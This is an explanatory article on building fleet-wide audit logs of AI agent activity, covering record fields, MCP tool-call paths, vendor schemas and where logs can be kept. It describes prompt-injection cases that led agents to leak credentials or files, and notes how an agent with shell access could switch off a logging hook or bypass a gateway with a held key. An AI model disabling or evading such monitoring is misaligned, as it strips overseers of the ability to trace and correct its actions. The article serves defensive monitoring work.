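# Fleet-wide audit logs of AI agent activity: what to record, how to keep secrets out, and how to search the result

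## What is a fleet-wide audit log of agent activity?

An audit log is a record that lets an organisation establish later who did what in its systems. A fleet-wide audit log of agent activity does this for every AI agent that the organisation runs or allows, across all its users, machines and vendors. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools (functions that read or change something outside the model) until it has completed a task. The log holds one short entry for each action, recording which tool the agent used, the outcome, on whose authority the agent acted and through which application. It excludes passwords, keys and tokens. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of security, lists accountability, regulatory compliance and the investigation of attacks as the reasons for keeping one.

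*An AI agent audit log for production access* (Dodds, 2026) describes a case that shows the need for such a log. On Monday morning, a customer tells a company that a batch of the customer's invoices was voided over the weekend. Several of the company's agents can reach the billing system, which an outside firm provides. That firm keeps its own log, but the log identifies callers only by API key, a string of characters that grants access to whoever presents it, and all the agents use the same key. The company therefore can't tell from the provider's log which agent voided the invoices or for whom. It can't even tell whether one of its agents made the requests, since anyone with a copy of the key would leave identical entries.

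Dodds wants to know four things about every action on a real system: which person the work ran as, which client started it (a chat, a command line or a schedule), what ran and what came back, and who last switched a recurring job on or off, and why. The last question is easy to forget, but a job set up in spring can void invoices in October with nobody at a keyboard. The post advertises Kody, a service that routes agents' work through one layer and records it there, but the questions apply whatever product a company buys.

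Few organisations could answer these questions quickly. Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome across all their agents. More than six in ten expected that reconstructing what one agent did the day before would take hours or days of manual work. These figures are rough indications, because respondents assessed their own abilities and the vendor sells a remedy.

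### The path of one tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Without tools, a model can only suggest steps, and a person has to create the ticket or send the email. MCP gives applications a common way to offer such actions to a model. The program that offers the tools is called a server. A billing server, for example, might have one tool that lists invoices and another that voids them. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

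Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application in front of the user the "host". The host creates a separate "client" for each server it connects to. People who keep audit logs use "client" more loosely, for the whole application through which an agent acts, such as a chat program, a coding tool or a scheduled job. An investigator needs this looser sense to find out where the work came from.

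Suppose the invoices went through a billing server of this kind. One call then takes the following path.

1. A user types a request, or a schedule fires. The client passes the request to the model, together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, here the voiding tool and an invoice number.
3. The client may ask the user to approve the call. It then sends the server a request that contains an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments.
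4. On the way the request may pass through a gateway, a service between agents and servers that can check, block or record calls.
5. The server checks the arguments and the caller's rights, and runs the function. Here that means a further request to the billing provider, with the provider's API key.
6. The provider voids the invoice and adds a line to its own log. The server sends a result back under the identifier of the original request, with an error flag if the function failed.
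7. The client hands the result to the model, which picks another tool or ends the task.

The client, the gateway, the server or the provider could each record agent activity, but they have access to different information. The client has the whole conversation, including calls that the user refused and that never left the machine. A gateway handles traffic from many clients at once. For remote servers, the July version of the Model Context Protocol puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can read it without unpacking the message (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). The server handles the call and its result but not the conversation, which the protocol's designers deliberately left with the host. The provider has the change itself and a key.

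Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes but does not require it. Some agent actions also don't go through MCP. In Dodds's case, the agents call the billing system directly, with a key from their own configuration files. These calls bypass any MCP gateway and server, so unless the client kept a record, the provider's log entry is the only trace of them.

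### Audit events, performance traces and transcripts

A single voided invoice can leave three kinds of record, and a team that has one kind may not have the others.

| Record | Purpose | Content | Main readers | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit event | To establish later who did what | One structured entry per action | Security team, auditors, investigators | Months to years |
| Performance trace | To find out why a request was slow or failed | The timed steps of one request, across every program that handled it | Engineers who run the service | Days to weeks, often for a sample of requests only |
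| Transcript | To understand why the agent acted as it did | The full text of a session: prompts, reasoning where available, tool calls and results | The agent's user, developers, investigators of one incident | Anything from nothing to years, depending on the client |

Traces are the easiest to mistake for an audit log, because both follow a call from program to program. Most tracing tools support the open standard OpenTelemetry. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves a field for a client to pass a trace's identifier with a call, so the server can add its own steps to the same trace. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers have also deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and point developers to OpenTelemetry or to a program's ordinary error output. These records help an engineer find out why the billing server took nine seconds to respond,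 but they do not by themselves establish on whose authority the agent acted.

Transcripts, by contrast, contain nearly everything about one session, including customer data and any password someone pasted into the chat, and they are scattered across laptops and vendors. Dodds grants that a single engineer who kept a transcript can sometimes use it to show who ran what. Transcripts do not show this across a team, and by his account vendor transcripts do not cover scheduled work.

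GitLab's *AI Governance*, a vendor's account of a dashboard now in beta, covers both audit events and transcripts. GitLab, a platform where developers store and review code, records every agent action as an audit event. A customer can stream these events to its SIEM (security information and event management) system, where a security team collects and searches events from all its software. For GitLab's own agents, a reviewer can also open a whole session, including the developer's prompt, the model and the tools, and download an unalterable copy as evidence. Collecting records from agents that run on developers' own machines takes more work. GitLab installs hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code. For two other coding tools, Cursor and Codex, a background job sends in the sessions every 30 minutes, so a security team may see that activity half an hour late.

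In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. They argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes too expensive to be practical, and that the data is held by several parties who do not share it. They advise companies to monitor high-stakes agents most heavily and to skip some steps and calls, much as network engineers learned to log one packet in a thousand. This advice suits traces and transcripts better than audit events, because a sample of one in a thousand gives a good estimate of how busy a network is but would almost certainly miss the call that voided a particular invoice. An event is also far smaller than a transcript, so a company can afford to keep events for every call that changes something and store the text selectively.

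### What changes when the user is an agent

When agents use employees' access, an employee's account name in a log is weaker evidence that the employee acted. Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks which AI tools its customers' staff connect to company systems, found that agents often work through the access grant or API key of the person who built them, or through a connection that a whole team shares. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," the company told customers in a report that Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) summarises. An agent's access may also stay the same after its creator changes jobs.

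The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap acknowledges a related gap. It notes that the protocol's authorization assumes a person with a browser who gives consent, but the caller is increasingly an agent that acts for someone absent, or that starts sub-agents which should have narrower rights than their parent. An audit event therefore has to identify both the user and the agent. Kody ties each scheduled job to a user by running it only after a person has switched it on in their own name, and by attributing every run to that person.

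Sessions are also harder to tell apart. When a person logs in, the login ties together everything they do until they log out. But one person can run a dozen agents at once, and MCP no longer groups each agent's actions into a session. The July version removed sessions from the protocol and lets a client mix unrelated requests on one connection, so a server must not treat a connection as a conversation. An investigator who sorted the billing server's log by connection could mistake two agents for one, or one agent for several. Whoever builds the log therefore has to add a session identifier.

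Arvind Parthasarathi, founder of the incident-response company CYGNVS, told IT Brew in *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but people tire of approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users, though they also interrupt the agent more. When approval is automatic, the log may be the first place a person could notice a bad call.

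The most important difference is that a model chooses the action. A user who writes "clean up the duplicate invoices" asks for a result without choosing the forty invoices that get deleted. The model may misjudge what counts as a duplicate. It may also follow instructions that somebody else planted in what it reads. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a case in which hidden text on a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. The log entry for such a call would record the correct user and client, but it would not be reliable evidence of what the user wanted.

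These mistakes may not be independent. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one model can appear in every agent built on it. For example, twenty agents might void the wrong invoices on the same night, each in a different employee's name. Each employee's history would show one odd event, so the pattern would be visible only in a log of the whole fleet.

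### How many agents there are, and what they can change

Nudge Security's figures, which Help Net Security reported in November 2026, are the most useful for an ordinary company. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own administration console and permissions.

Some companies have far more. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports on a conference speech by Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike. He said a Fortune 500 customer had switched on agent discovery in August and found 18,000 agents on its machines, having approved 300. The figure comes from one unnamed customer, and the speech launched a product. The two vendors also count different agents. CrowdStrike's sensor finds those on employees'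 computers, while Nudge's figures cover those that employees build inside web platforms, which tools on the computers miss. Neither number covers a whole fleet, and a log of only one of these groups would also be incomplete.

The share of agent tools that can change something is usually said to have risen from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen quote this figure as a measure of the tools that agents use. It comes from a study by Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. He had a language model sort them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify things outside, for example by editing a file or sending money. Human validators agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

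The 65% is a share of downloads, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data. By simple count, action tools make up 36% of the collection. Each download installs every tool on a server, including those that no agent ever calls. Stein acknowledges that the sample also leans towards software developers. The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can alter things, but weak evidence about what share of tool calls alter things.

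General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, accounted for most of the rise. They are awkward to log because the tool's name shows little about what the agent did with it. An entry for a successful browser click could mean that the agent opened an invoice or that it voided one.

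## What should the record of one agent action contain?

If the company with the voided invoices had kept an audit log, the entry for one of them might have looked like the one below. In this example, a scheduled job started an agent that prepares the month-end accounts. That agent passed the search for duplicate invoices to a sub-agent, which voided the invoice at 2:14 on Saturday morning. All names and values are fictitious.

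```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "event_id": "01a0ff8a-490a-7c40-9b1f-5e2a8d604c13",
  "event_type": "tool_call_finished",
  "time": "2026-10-03T02:14:07.882Z",
  "call_id": "call-58d1",
  "session_id": "ses-7f20",
  "parent_session_id": "ses-7e91",
  "trace_id": "9c41d0a2be7748f1a6035d2e8b17f4c9",
  "server": {
    "id": "billing-prod",
    "address": "https://mcp.billing.example.com",
    "claimed_name": "billing-tools",
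    "claimed_version": "4.2.0"
  },
  "tool": {
    "name": "void_invoice",
    "definition_fingerprint": "71c0e94b",
    "target": "invoice:INV-20418"
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "succeeded",
    "reported_by": "server",
    "duration_ms": 641,
    "effect": "confirmed",
    "provider_reference": "chg-77120"
  },
  "user": {
    "id": "u-2093",
    "issuer": "https://login.example.com",
    "verified_by": "signed_token",
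    "present": false
  },
  "client": {
    "registered_id": "job-runner-prod",
    "claimed_name": "nightly-jobs",
    "claimed_version": "2.8.1"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "agent-duplicate-finder",
    "version": "14",
    "model": "example-model-3"
  },
  "delegation": {
    "mode": "scheduled",
    "chain": ["u-2093", "agent-month-end", "agent-duplicate-finder"],
    "job_id": "job-311",
    "activated_by": "u-2093",
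    "activated_at": "2026-04-14T09:30:12Z",
    "reason": "Month-end clean-up",
    "credential_id": "cred-0096",
    "scopes": ["invoices:void"]
  },
  "policy": {
    "decision": "allow",
    "rule": "void-under-500-eur",
    "rule_version": "37",
    "approver": null
  }
}
```

The five core fields are `server`, `tool`, `user`, `client` and `outcome`. The other fields link the event to related events and show who allowed the action.

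### Authenticated and claimed values

A value is authenticated if the program that writes the log checked it against something the sender could not easily fake, such as a signed token, and claimed if the program only copied what the sender wrote. The example adds the prefix `claimed_` to names that a client or server reports about itself, because an investigator who mistakes a claimed name for an authenticated one may accuse the wrong person or tool.

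The **server** field identifies the system that the agent reached. The tool's name alone can be ambiguous because the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers. It gives the example of two servers that each offer a tool named `search`. One might search the public web and the other the customer database. The specification also warns against telling servers apart by the names they report, because two servers can report the same one. The example record therefore takes `id` from the company's own list of approved servers and `address` from the connection. For a remote server, a web certificate ties that address to whoever controls it. A local server, which runs as a program on an employee's computer, has no such certificate, so the log needs the program's package name and version instead.

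**Tool.** Without the tool's name, an entry would look the same whether the agent had listed invoices or voided them. The name is good evidence of what the agent requested, but weaker evidence of what the function did, since the server's developer chose the name and can change the code behind it. Chi, in *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like*, recommends recording a version with every tool name. The protocol's tool definitions have no version field, so the example stores a fingerprint of the tool's description and the arguments it accepts. If the fingerprint changed on Friday and strange calls began on Saturday, the change is a possible cause, though the code can also change without affecting the fingerprint.

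Vendors disagree about how much of a call's arguments and result to keep. Chi would store the full input and output, with secrets removed, along with the last turns of the conversation, so that an engineer can repeat the call in a test system. Obot's *What to Log When an Agent Calls a Tool*, a gateway vendor's guide, recommends keeping the full arguments, with secrets removed, but only the size and fingerprint of the result. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, excludes arguments to keep customer data out of the log. Under Solace's rule, the company's log would list the calls to `void_invoice` without the invoice numbers.

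The example keeps only a `target`, the invoice number, which is enough to answer the customer and much less sensitive than the full invoice. For a tool that sends email, the target could be the recipient. A tool that runs arbitrary commands has no short target, so the log has to keep more of the command text.

**User.** This field identifies the person on whose authority the agent acted. Without it, nobody can check whether that person was allowed to void invoices. Solace's software verifies a signed token, then records the user's identifier from it but not the token itself. An email address supplied by the agent as an argument would be much weaker evidence, because the model could have taken it from a document. Even a verified token shows only that the caller held a valid token for this person. In the example, `present` is false because nobody was at a keyboard.

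Names make poor identifiers. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, which documents the audit log of a monitoring service, tells customers to search by user ID because the name field holds a person's full name. In Solace's log, the user ID may be an email address, an employee number or something else, depending on the company's login system. A company with two login systems can end up with two identifiers for one person, or with one identifier shared by two people. The `issuer` field shows which login system the identifier came from.

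The **client** field shows where the work started, so the company can tell a nightly job from an employee typing into a chat. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients send their name and version with every request, but this is optional, and the protocol does not verify what they send, so any script can send the name of a well-known coding tool. The specification says the name is meant for display, logging and debugging, and that developers should not rely on it for security decisions.

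A registered client identity is stronger evidence. The service that issues tokens needs an identifier for a client before it can give the client a token. It can put that identifier in the signed token, where the client can't alter it. How much this proves depends on how the client registered. With dynamic registration, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers deprecated in July, a program can register itself under any name it chooses. The replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, uses a web address as the identifier, and the client's developer publishes a description of the client at that address. This ties the identity to whoever controls the address, but on an employee's computer one program may still be able to pass itself off as another.

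Both the registered identifier and the claimed name are worth keeping because a mismatch between them should be investigated, for example if a client registered as the company's job runner suddenly reports the name of a chat program.

### Identifiers that connect events

Most investigations require reconstructing a sequence of events, so each event needs its own `event_id`. Obot recommends a type of identifier that sorts by time. The request ID that a client assigns under the Model Context Protocol can't serve as the `event_id` because it only has to differ from the IDs of that client's other unanswered requests. Two clients can both send request 2, and the same client can use the number again an hour later.

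Timestamps alone don't always give the right order of events, because two events can share a millisecond and clocks on different machines drift apart. Solace adds a counter that goes up by one with each event, and a random identifier for the running process. Together they give the exact order within one process, but the order across machines still depends on the clocks.

The `call_id` stays the same if the client has to repeat a request. A server can reply that it needs more information, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then resends the request with the answer and a new request number. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the request is lost and the client has to resend it, also with a new number, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Without a shared `call_id`, an investigator would count one attempt to void an invoice as two.

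The `session_id` groups the actions of one run, and `parent_session_id` links a sub-agent's run to the run of the agent that started it. The protocol has no field for either, but developers can add their own fields to a request under a prefix based on a web domain. A client could therefore send the session identifier as `com.example/session-id`, though the value would still be only the client's claim.

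The `trace_id` identifies the performance trace of the same request. Chi suggests using it to link the chat message, the model call and the tool call, which saves work for companies that already keep traces. But many companies keep only a sample of their traces, so the trace may be missing, and the audit event has to make sense without it.

The `agent` field records which agent acted, its version and its model. According to Obot's guide, the model is probably the most important detail about the actor for finding out why something happened. GitLab also records it with each agent action. If a fault in one model affects twenty agents, an investigator can use this field to find them all.

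### Delegation: who acted and who authorised it

An agent acts with authority that somebody else gave it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get and use permissions. They argue that the credential alone does not show whether a call was legitimate, because the person who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different. They describe a chain of authority that runs from a human user through the organisation that set up the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. In a well-built system, no link passes on more authority than it received.

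An agent can use authority that the person it acts for does not have, a danger security researchers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a junior employee who may read invoices but not void them might ask an agent whose credential allows both to void one. If the log records only the agent, the call looks legitimate because the agent's credential permitted it. Recording the employee as well lets an investigator compare the action with what the employee was allowed to do.

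How the person authorised the action also matters:

- **The user is present.** Someone asks for the work and may approve individual calls. The log should distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one, because otherwise an employee who switched off the prompts would appear to have approved every call.
- **The job runs on a schedule.** The person made the decision earlier, possibly months before. The example records who activated the job, when and why. That person may since have left the company, so somebody also has to keep a current list of who is responsible for each job.
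- **Another agent started this one.** The sub-agent's run may begin without any human message, so a log of that run alone would contain nobody to ask. The `chain` in the example leads back from the sub-agent to the person.

Kody, the service in Dodds's example, attributes each scheduled run to the person who switched the job on. Datadog labels an action "interactive" if a user was present and approved it, and "autonomous" if a system event triggered it. Its security agent runs in autonomous mode, and its events contain no authorising user because no human was involved at the time. But somebody at the company enabled the agent, and an investigator has to look elsewhere to find out who. Kody's approach is more useful for accountability, as long as the event also shows that the person was absent.

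The `credential_id` identifies the key or token used for the call without revealing it, and `scopes` lists what that key or token permits. The `policy` field records the rule that allowed or blocked the call and the version of the rule that applied that night. Here the approver is `null` because the rule permits small amounts without approval. When a manager has to approve a call, the log should identify both the manager and the user. Some teams also add a risk tag, such as "destructive".

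### What counts as success, failure or neither

The outcome describes what became of a call. Five categories cover the possibilities, and they differ in what an investigator can conclude from them.

| Outcome | Definition | Did anything change? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The server returned a final result without reporting an error | Probably |
| Failed | The server returned an error | Probably not, though part of the work may have gone through |
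| Denied | A person or an automatic check refused the call before the function ran | No |
| Timed out | The caller stopped waiting for a reply | Unknown |
| Not completed | The call started, but no final reply arrived, for example because the connection broke or nobody supplied the information that the server asked for | Unknown |

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can report failure in two ways. If the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server sends a protocol error. If the tool exists but fails, perhaps because the billing provider is down, the server sends an ordinary result in which a field named `isError` is true. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that this second kind is technically a successful response. The result also has the type "complete". A program that counts only protocol errors would therefore record the failed attempt as a success.

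Denied calls belong in the log because they show what an agent tried to do. If an agent tries to void three hundred invoices and a limit blocks every attempt, no invoice changes, but someone should look into it before the limit changes. Obot notes that denied calls also help a team review attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. Denials are easy to lose. If the user refuses a call in the client, the server never receives the call. If the billing provider refuses it, the refusal usually comes back as a tool error and looks like any other failure. Solace logs such refusals as warnings, together with cancelled calls and invalid input, and advises customers to set alerts for unexpected errors first. A team that sets only those alerts won't be notified when an agent repeatedly attempts actions the provider doesn't allow.

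A server may finish the work after the caller has given up, so a time-out should not be recorded as a failure. The protocol has no standard code for time-outs. The client's software generates the error, and under the specification, developers should make sure it can't be mistaken for a reply from the server. The `reported_by` field distinguishes the two. This matters when the client tries again, because a second refund request could send the money twice, whereas an invoice can be voided only once.

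Finding calls that never finished requires one event logged before each call and another when the reply arrives. The example above is the second of such a pair. Solace's software logs a tool call only after the tool returns. If the process crashes during the call, the only trace is an earlier event recording that the user had permission. Solace logs granted permissions at the "debug" level, which companies often discard in normal operation to save space, so an agent could void an invoice before the crash and leave no entry.

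A call can return successfully without making the intended change. The billing server might accept the request, only for the provider to reject it an hour later, or the tool might find no matching invoice and return without an error. In the example, `effect` is "confirmed" because the server read the invoice back from the provider and found it void, and `provider_reference` points to the provider's own record of the change. The schemas that Obot, Chi and Solace publish have no separate field for this. Reading back every change would add many requests, so a company might do it only for payments, deletions and similar actions, and mark the rest "unconfirmed".

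To find out whether the user wanted this particular invoice voided, an investigator can use the `session_id` to look for the transcript.

### How existing schemas differ

Few companies can design their log from scratch, because much of their agent activity data arrives in formats that vendors chose. Four of these formats appear below.

| Vendor | What one record describes | Field for the agent | Field for the person | Session |
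|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An action on the platform, such as opening a pull request | `actor_is_agent` marks the actor as an agent | `user` | `agent_session_id` |
| Datadog | An action in Datadog | `usr` | `delegator`, if there is one | A link to other events, for calls through its MCP server |
| Microsoft | Typically an interaction with an AI application | `AgentId` | `ActorName` and `ActorUserId` | `ThreadID` |
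| Solace | A permission decision or a finished tool call, among others | `agentName` | `userID` | `sessionID` |

The most serious disagreement is over what "user" means. In GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, `user` is the person who started the agent's work. In Datadog's log, `usr` is the agent, and the person is recorded in `delegator`. An analyst who searches the user field in both logs for an employee will find the work of the employee's agents in GitHub, but only what the employee did by hand in Datadog. An analyst who doesn't know about this difference could conclude that the employee had nothing to do with a change the employee's agent made. Datadog warns about this and supplies a query that searches both fields.

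A Datadog event without agent fields could come from a person, a script or an agent. Datadog's agent fields cover only some of its own agents and only some of their actions. For example, Datadog tracks one of its chat agents on the agent's full page but not in the smaller panel that opens beside other work. It also doesn't distinguish agents that customers built themselves or bought elsewhere from ordinary use of an API key.

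One advantage of GitHub's format for investigators is that its events describe the change itself, such as a new pull request, rather than a request to make one. GitHub also offers some large customers a preview of a second stream, which contains the text of requests to its Copilot assistant and the responses. But this stream identifies users by number, whereas the example identifier in the audit events is a login name. The second stream's published fields also leave out the agent session, so matching its records to the audit events may take some guesswork based on user and time.

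According to Microsoft's description of the schema, an audit record in Purview, its compliance product, usually covers one interaction between a user and an AI application, and can include the conversation thread, the messages and the resources the application accessed. One interaction can involve several files, so a count of these records can't be compared with a count of tool calls. An ordinary enterprise subscription doesn't cover records from competitors' AI applications, and customers pay for those by volume. A company that hasn't set this up may have a detailed record of the use of Microsoft's own Copilot products and nothing comparable for other AI applications.

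The identifiers need checking too. Microsoft describes the `AgentId` field in one of its tables as a version number or version ID. If that is accurate, a search for one value could miss everything the agent did before its last update.

Open standards could reduce these differences, but the two most relevant ones are unfinished or incomplete for this purpose. OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard, publishes conventions for naming the fields that describe AI activity. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, these cover operations such as creating an agent, which the older conventions for web requests and databases could not describe. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has "Development" status and specifies that existing software should not switch to a newer version by default. A company can therefore receive old field names from one program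 and new ones from another, depending on a setting.

The conventions have also changed. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, reports that version 1.42.0 of the main OpenTelemetry conventions moved the AI definitions to a separate repository and deprecated the old ones. The list still on OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page includes a session identifier and the opening handshake, both of which the Model Context Protocol dropped in July. Developers can also easily guess a field name wrong. According to OpenObserve, the tool's name belongs in `gen_ai.tool.name`, and the more obvious `mcp.tool.name` does not exist in the conventions. A search for the wrong name returns nothing, the same result as if the agent had called no tools.

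The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events, is closer to what an audit log needs. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added optional fields for AI activity. lmodel's *Class*, a reference page generated from the schema, lists one field that describes the model and another that describes the communication, including the client and session. Developers can attach them to general events such as a call to an outside service or a database query. Neither description mentions who authorised an agent. OWASP, a security organisation, shows how to record a tool call in OCSF and puts the agent in the user field, much as Datadog does. AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started to work together, so the two may converge.

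Until they do, a company with several vendors has to translate each format into its own. For every source, someone has to work out which fields identify the person and the agent, and check again when the vendor changes its format. Writing "unknown" is safer than leaving a field empty or assuming that the actor was human, since an empty field in Datadog's log doesn't show whether the actor was a human or an agent. The company should also keep the original record alongside the translated one. If an engineer discovers in October that the translation has confused agents with users since June, the company can use the originals to correct four months of entries.

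## Where should actions be recorded, and how far can the record be trusted?

A company can record what its agents do at five points: in the client on the user's machine, in a gateway, on the tool server, on the model vendor's servers, or in the operating system and network. None of these points gives a complete record, and at each one someone could falsify the log.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record | How an agent's work can escape it |
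|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the client | Prompts, tool calls, refusals by the user, commands on the user's machine | What happened inside a remote service | The user, or an agent with the user's rights | The user switches the hook off or uses another client |
| Gateway | Calls and results from many clients, and decisions to allow or block them | The conversation, and commands on the user's machine | Whoever administers the gateway | The agent calls the service directly with a key |
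| Tool server | The function that ran, and often its effect | The conversation, and calls to other servers | Whoever runs the server | The agent reaches the same data by another route |
| Model vendor's servers | Prompts, the model's replies, and the tool results that the client sends back | Whether those tool results are true | The vendor, and the client for tool results | The user turns to another vendor, a personal account or a model on their own hardware |
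| Operating system or network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for an action, and what a remote service did | An administrator of the machine | The agent runs on a machine without the recorder, such as a vendor's cloud |

A hook is a small program that the client runs at fixed moments, such as before and after each tool call. It can give the fullest account, because it covers commands on the laptop as well as the conversation, but it is the easiest to falsify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an operating system's protected core writes its audit trail, whereas an agent's transcript comes from the program under audit and sits in files that the agent's own tools can change. The hook's settings often sit in ordinary files too, so an agent that can run commands may be able to switch the hook off.

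A gateway runs on a machine that the user doesn't control. Surapani and colleagues apply to agents an old security principle called complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. A gateway that checks every tool call can also record it, but only if the agents have no other route. Dodds's agents could bypass a gateway because they held the billing key. If the company replaced that key and stored the new one only in the gateway, a direct call would fail. A gateway still wouldn't cover commands that an agent runs on a laptop, such as deleting a file.

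The company usually administers its own gateway, so the gateway's record is good evidence against a dishonest employee but weaker evidence in a dispute between the company and a customer. A digital signature doesn't change this if the company holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reviewed projects that issue signed records of agent actions and found that several leave the key with the agent's operator.

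Figuera proposes that the service that receives a call should sign instead. The billing provider would sign a receipt for each voided invoice, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. The company could not later forge or alter the receipt. Figuera concedes that an agent leaves no receipt if it never calls a participating service, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

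The model vendor's servers process every prompt and reply, and the user can't delete anything from them. But many tools run outside those servers. If the client voids an invoice and reports to the model that it found no invoice, the vendor's record will contain the model's genuine request and the client's false result.

Recording in the operating system captures actions that the other recording points miss. An agent can take many actions by running one script from the shell, and the client's log may show only that the script succeeded. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a recorder built on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of an operating system. The recorder copies the agent's messages to and from the model, follows every program that the agent starts, and links the two. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to read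 a system file and send it to an outside server. The recorder logged 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9% (2.9% on average), though the team ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it.

Without the model's messages, a harmless script and a malicious one can produce much the same log entries. AgentSight links messages to actions by their timing, by matching text and by which program started which, so each link is an inference. Zheng and colleagues describe the system's boundaries as tamper-proof. That is too strong for a laptop whose user has administrator rights, because the user can stop the recorder.

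A company can cover more by combining records from two places. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, OpenAI matches security alerts from computers with logs from its coding tool Codex, which include prompts and approvals, to tell legitimate work from incidents.

### WorkOS's log for coding agents

WorkOS's *One audit trail for every coding agent, and what it proves* (2026) describes a client-side log in unusual detail and openly discusses the log's weaknesses. WorkOS, which sells login and audit-log services, built plugins for four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and pi. An event travels from the laptop to the log in four steps.

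1. The plugin builds the event on the laptop. It includes fingerprints and short previews of prompts and commands, plus token counts (tokens are the units of text by which vendors charge).
2. The laptop sends the event to a proxy and identifies itself with a device certificate, a digital ID that company laptops often already have. Cloudflare, a network company, checks the certificate and turns away any machine without a valid one.
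3. The proxy looks up the laptop's serial number in the company's device-management system and finds the employee. It adds the employee, the organisation and the network address to the event, and discards anything that the laptop claimed about its own identity.
4. The proxy forwards the event to WorkOS with an API key that no laptop ever holds.

The last step matters because WorkOS doesn't offer a key that can only add audit events. Its keys give full access, so a thief who found one on a laptop could take over the company's whole WorkOS environment. With this design, a thief could only add events in that laptop's name, and the proxy limits how many.

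The certificate makes the `user` field much more trustworthy, but the rest of the event is still unverified. In WorkOS's example of an entry for a deleted file, the proxy can establish which employee's laptop sent the event, when, and from what address, but not that the file ever existed, because the plugin assembled the event on a machine that the employee administers. The employee could send a false event or stop events altogether, and neither requires administrator rights. WorkOS worries less about false events than about missing ones, because false events arrive under the sender's own name and can't incriminate a colleague.

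Even the link to a person can be out of date. The proxy stores each match between a laptop and an employee for 24 hours by default, and keeps using the old match if the device-management system is down. If a laptop is reassigned in the morning, its events could carry the previous user's name for the rest of the day.

WorkOS looks for employees who have stopped sending events by comparing the audit log with Anthropic's report of the tokens billed for each person. If Anthropic billed tokens for an engineer who has no audit events, some events must be missing.

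This check can't show whether a session that sent events sent all of them. The bill gives a quantity of text but doesn't list actions, and that quantity doesn't correspond to a fixed number of events. If an agent runs forty commands and the user suppresses the event for one, the bill is the same as if the log were complete. Adding invented events wouldn't change it either. The plugin reports its own token counts, but these come from the laptop, so a user who removes an event could adjust them too. The check also depends on the company receiving the bill. If an engineer uses a personal account and no plugin, the company has neither a charge nor an event to compare.

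WorkOS would prefer to compare two records of the same work, one from the vendor's servers and one from the laptop. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta service that provides part of this by letting large customers download a transcript of each session from Anthropic's servers, with a verified user ID. Comparing the transcript with the laptop's record would reveal any requests the model made that the laptop didn't report. The announcement lists the content of web and MCP tool calls but doesn't mention shell commands, so a company should test whether those appear. WorkOS also wants vendors to sign a receipt for every turn a model completes, and wrote in August that no vendor offered one.

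### Fail-open and fail-closed logging

Somebody has to decide in advance whether agents may work while the log is unavailable. With fail-open logging, agents carry on and their actions may go unrecorded. Fail-closed logging prevents any action from starting until the log confirms that it has stored the first event.

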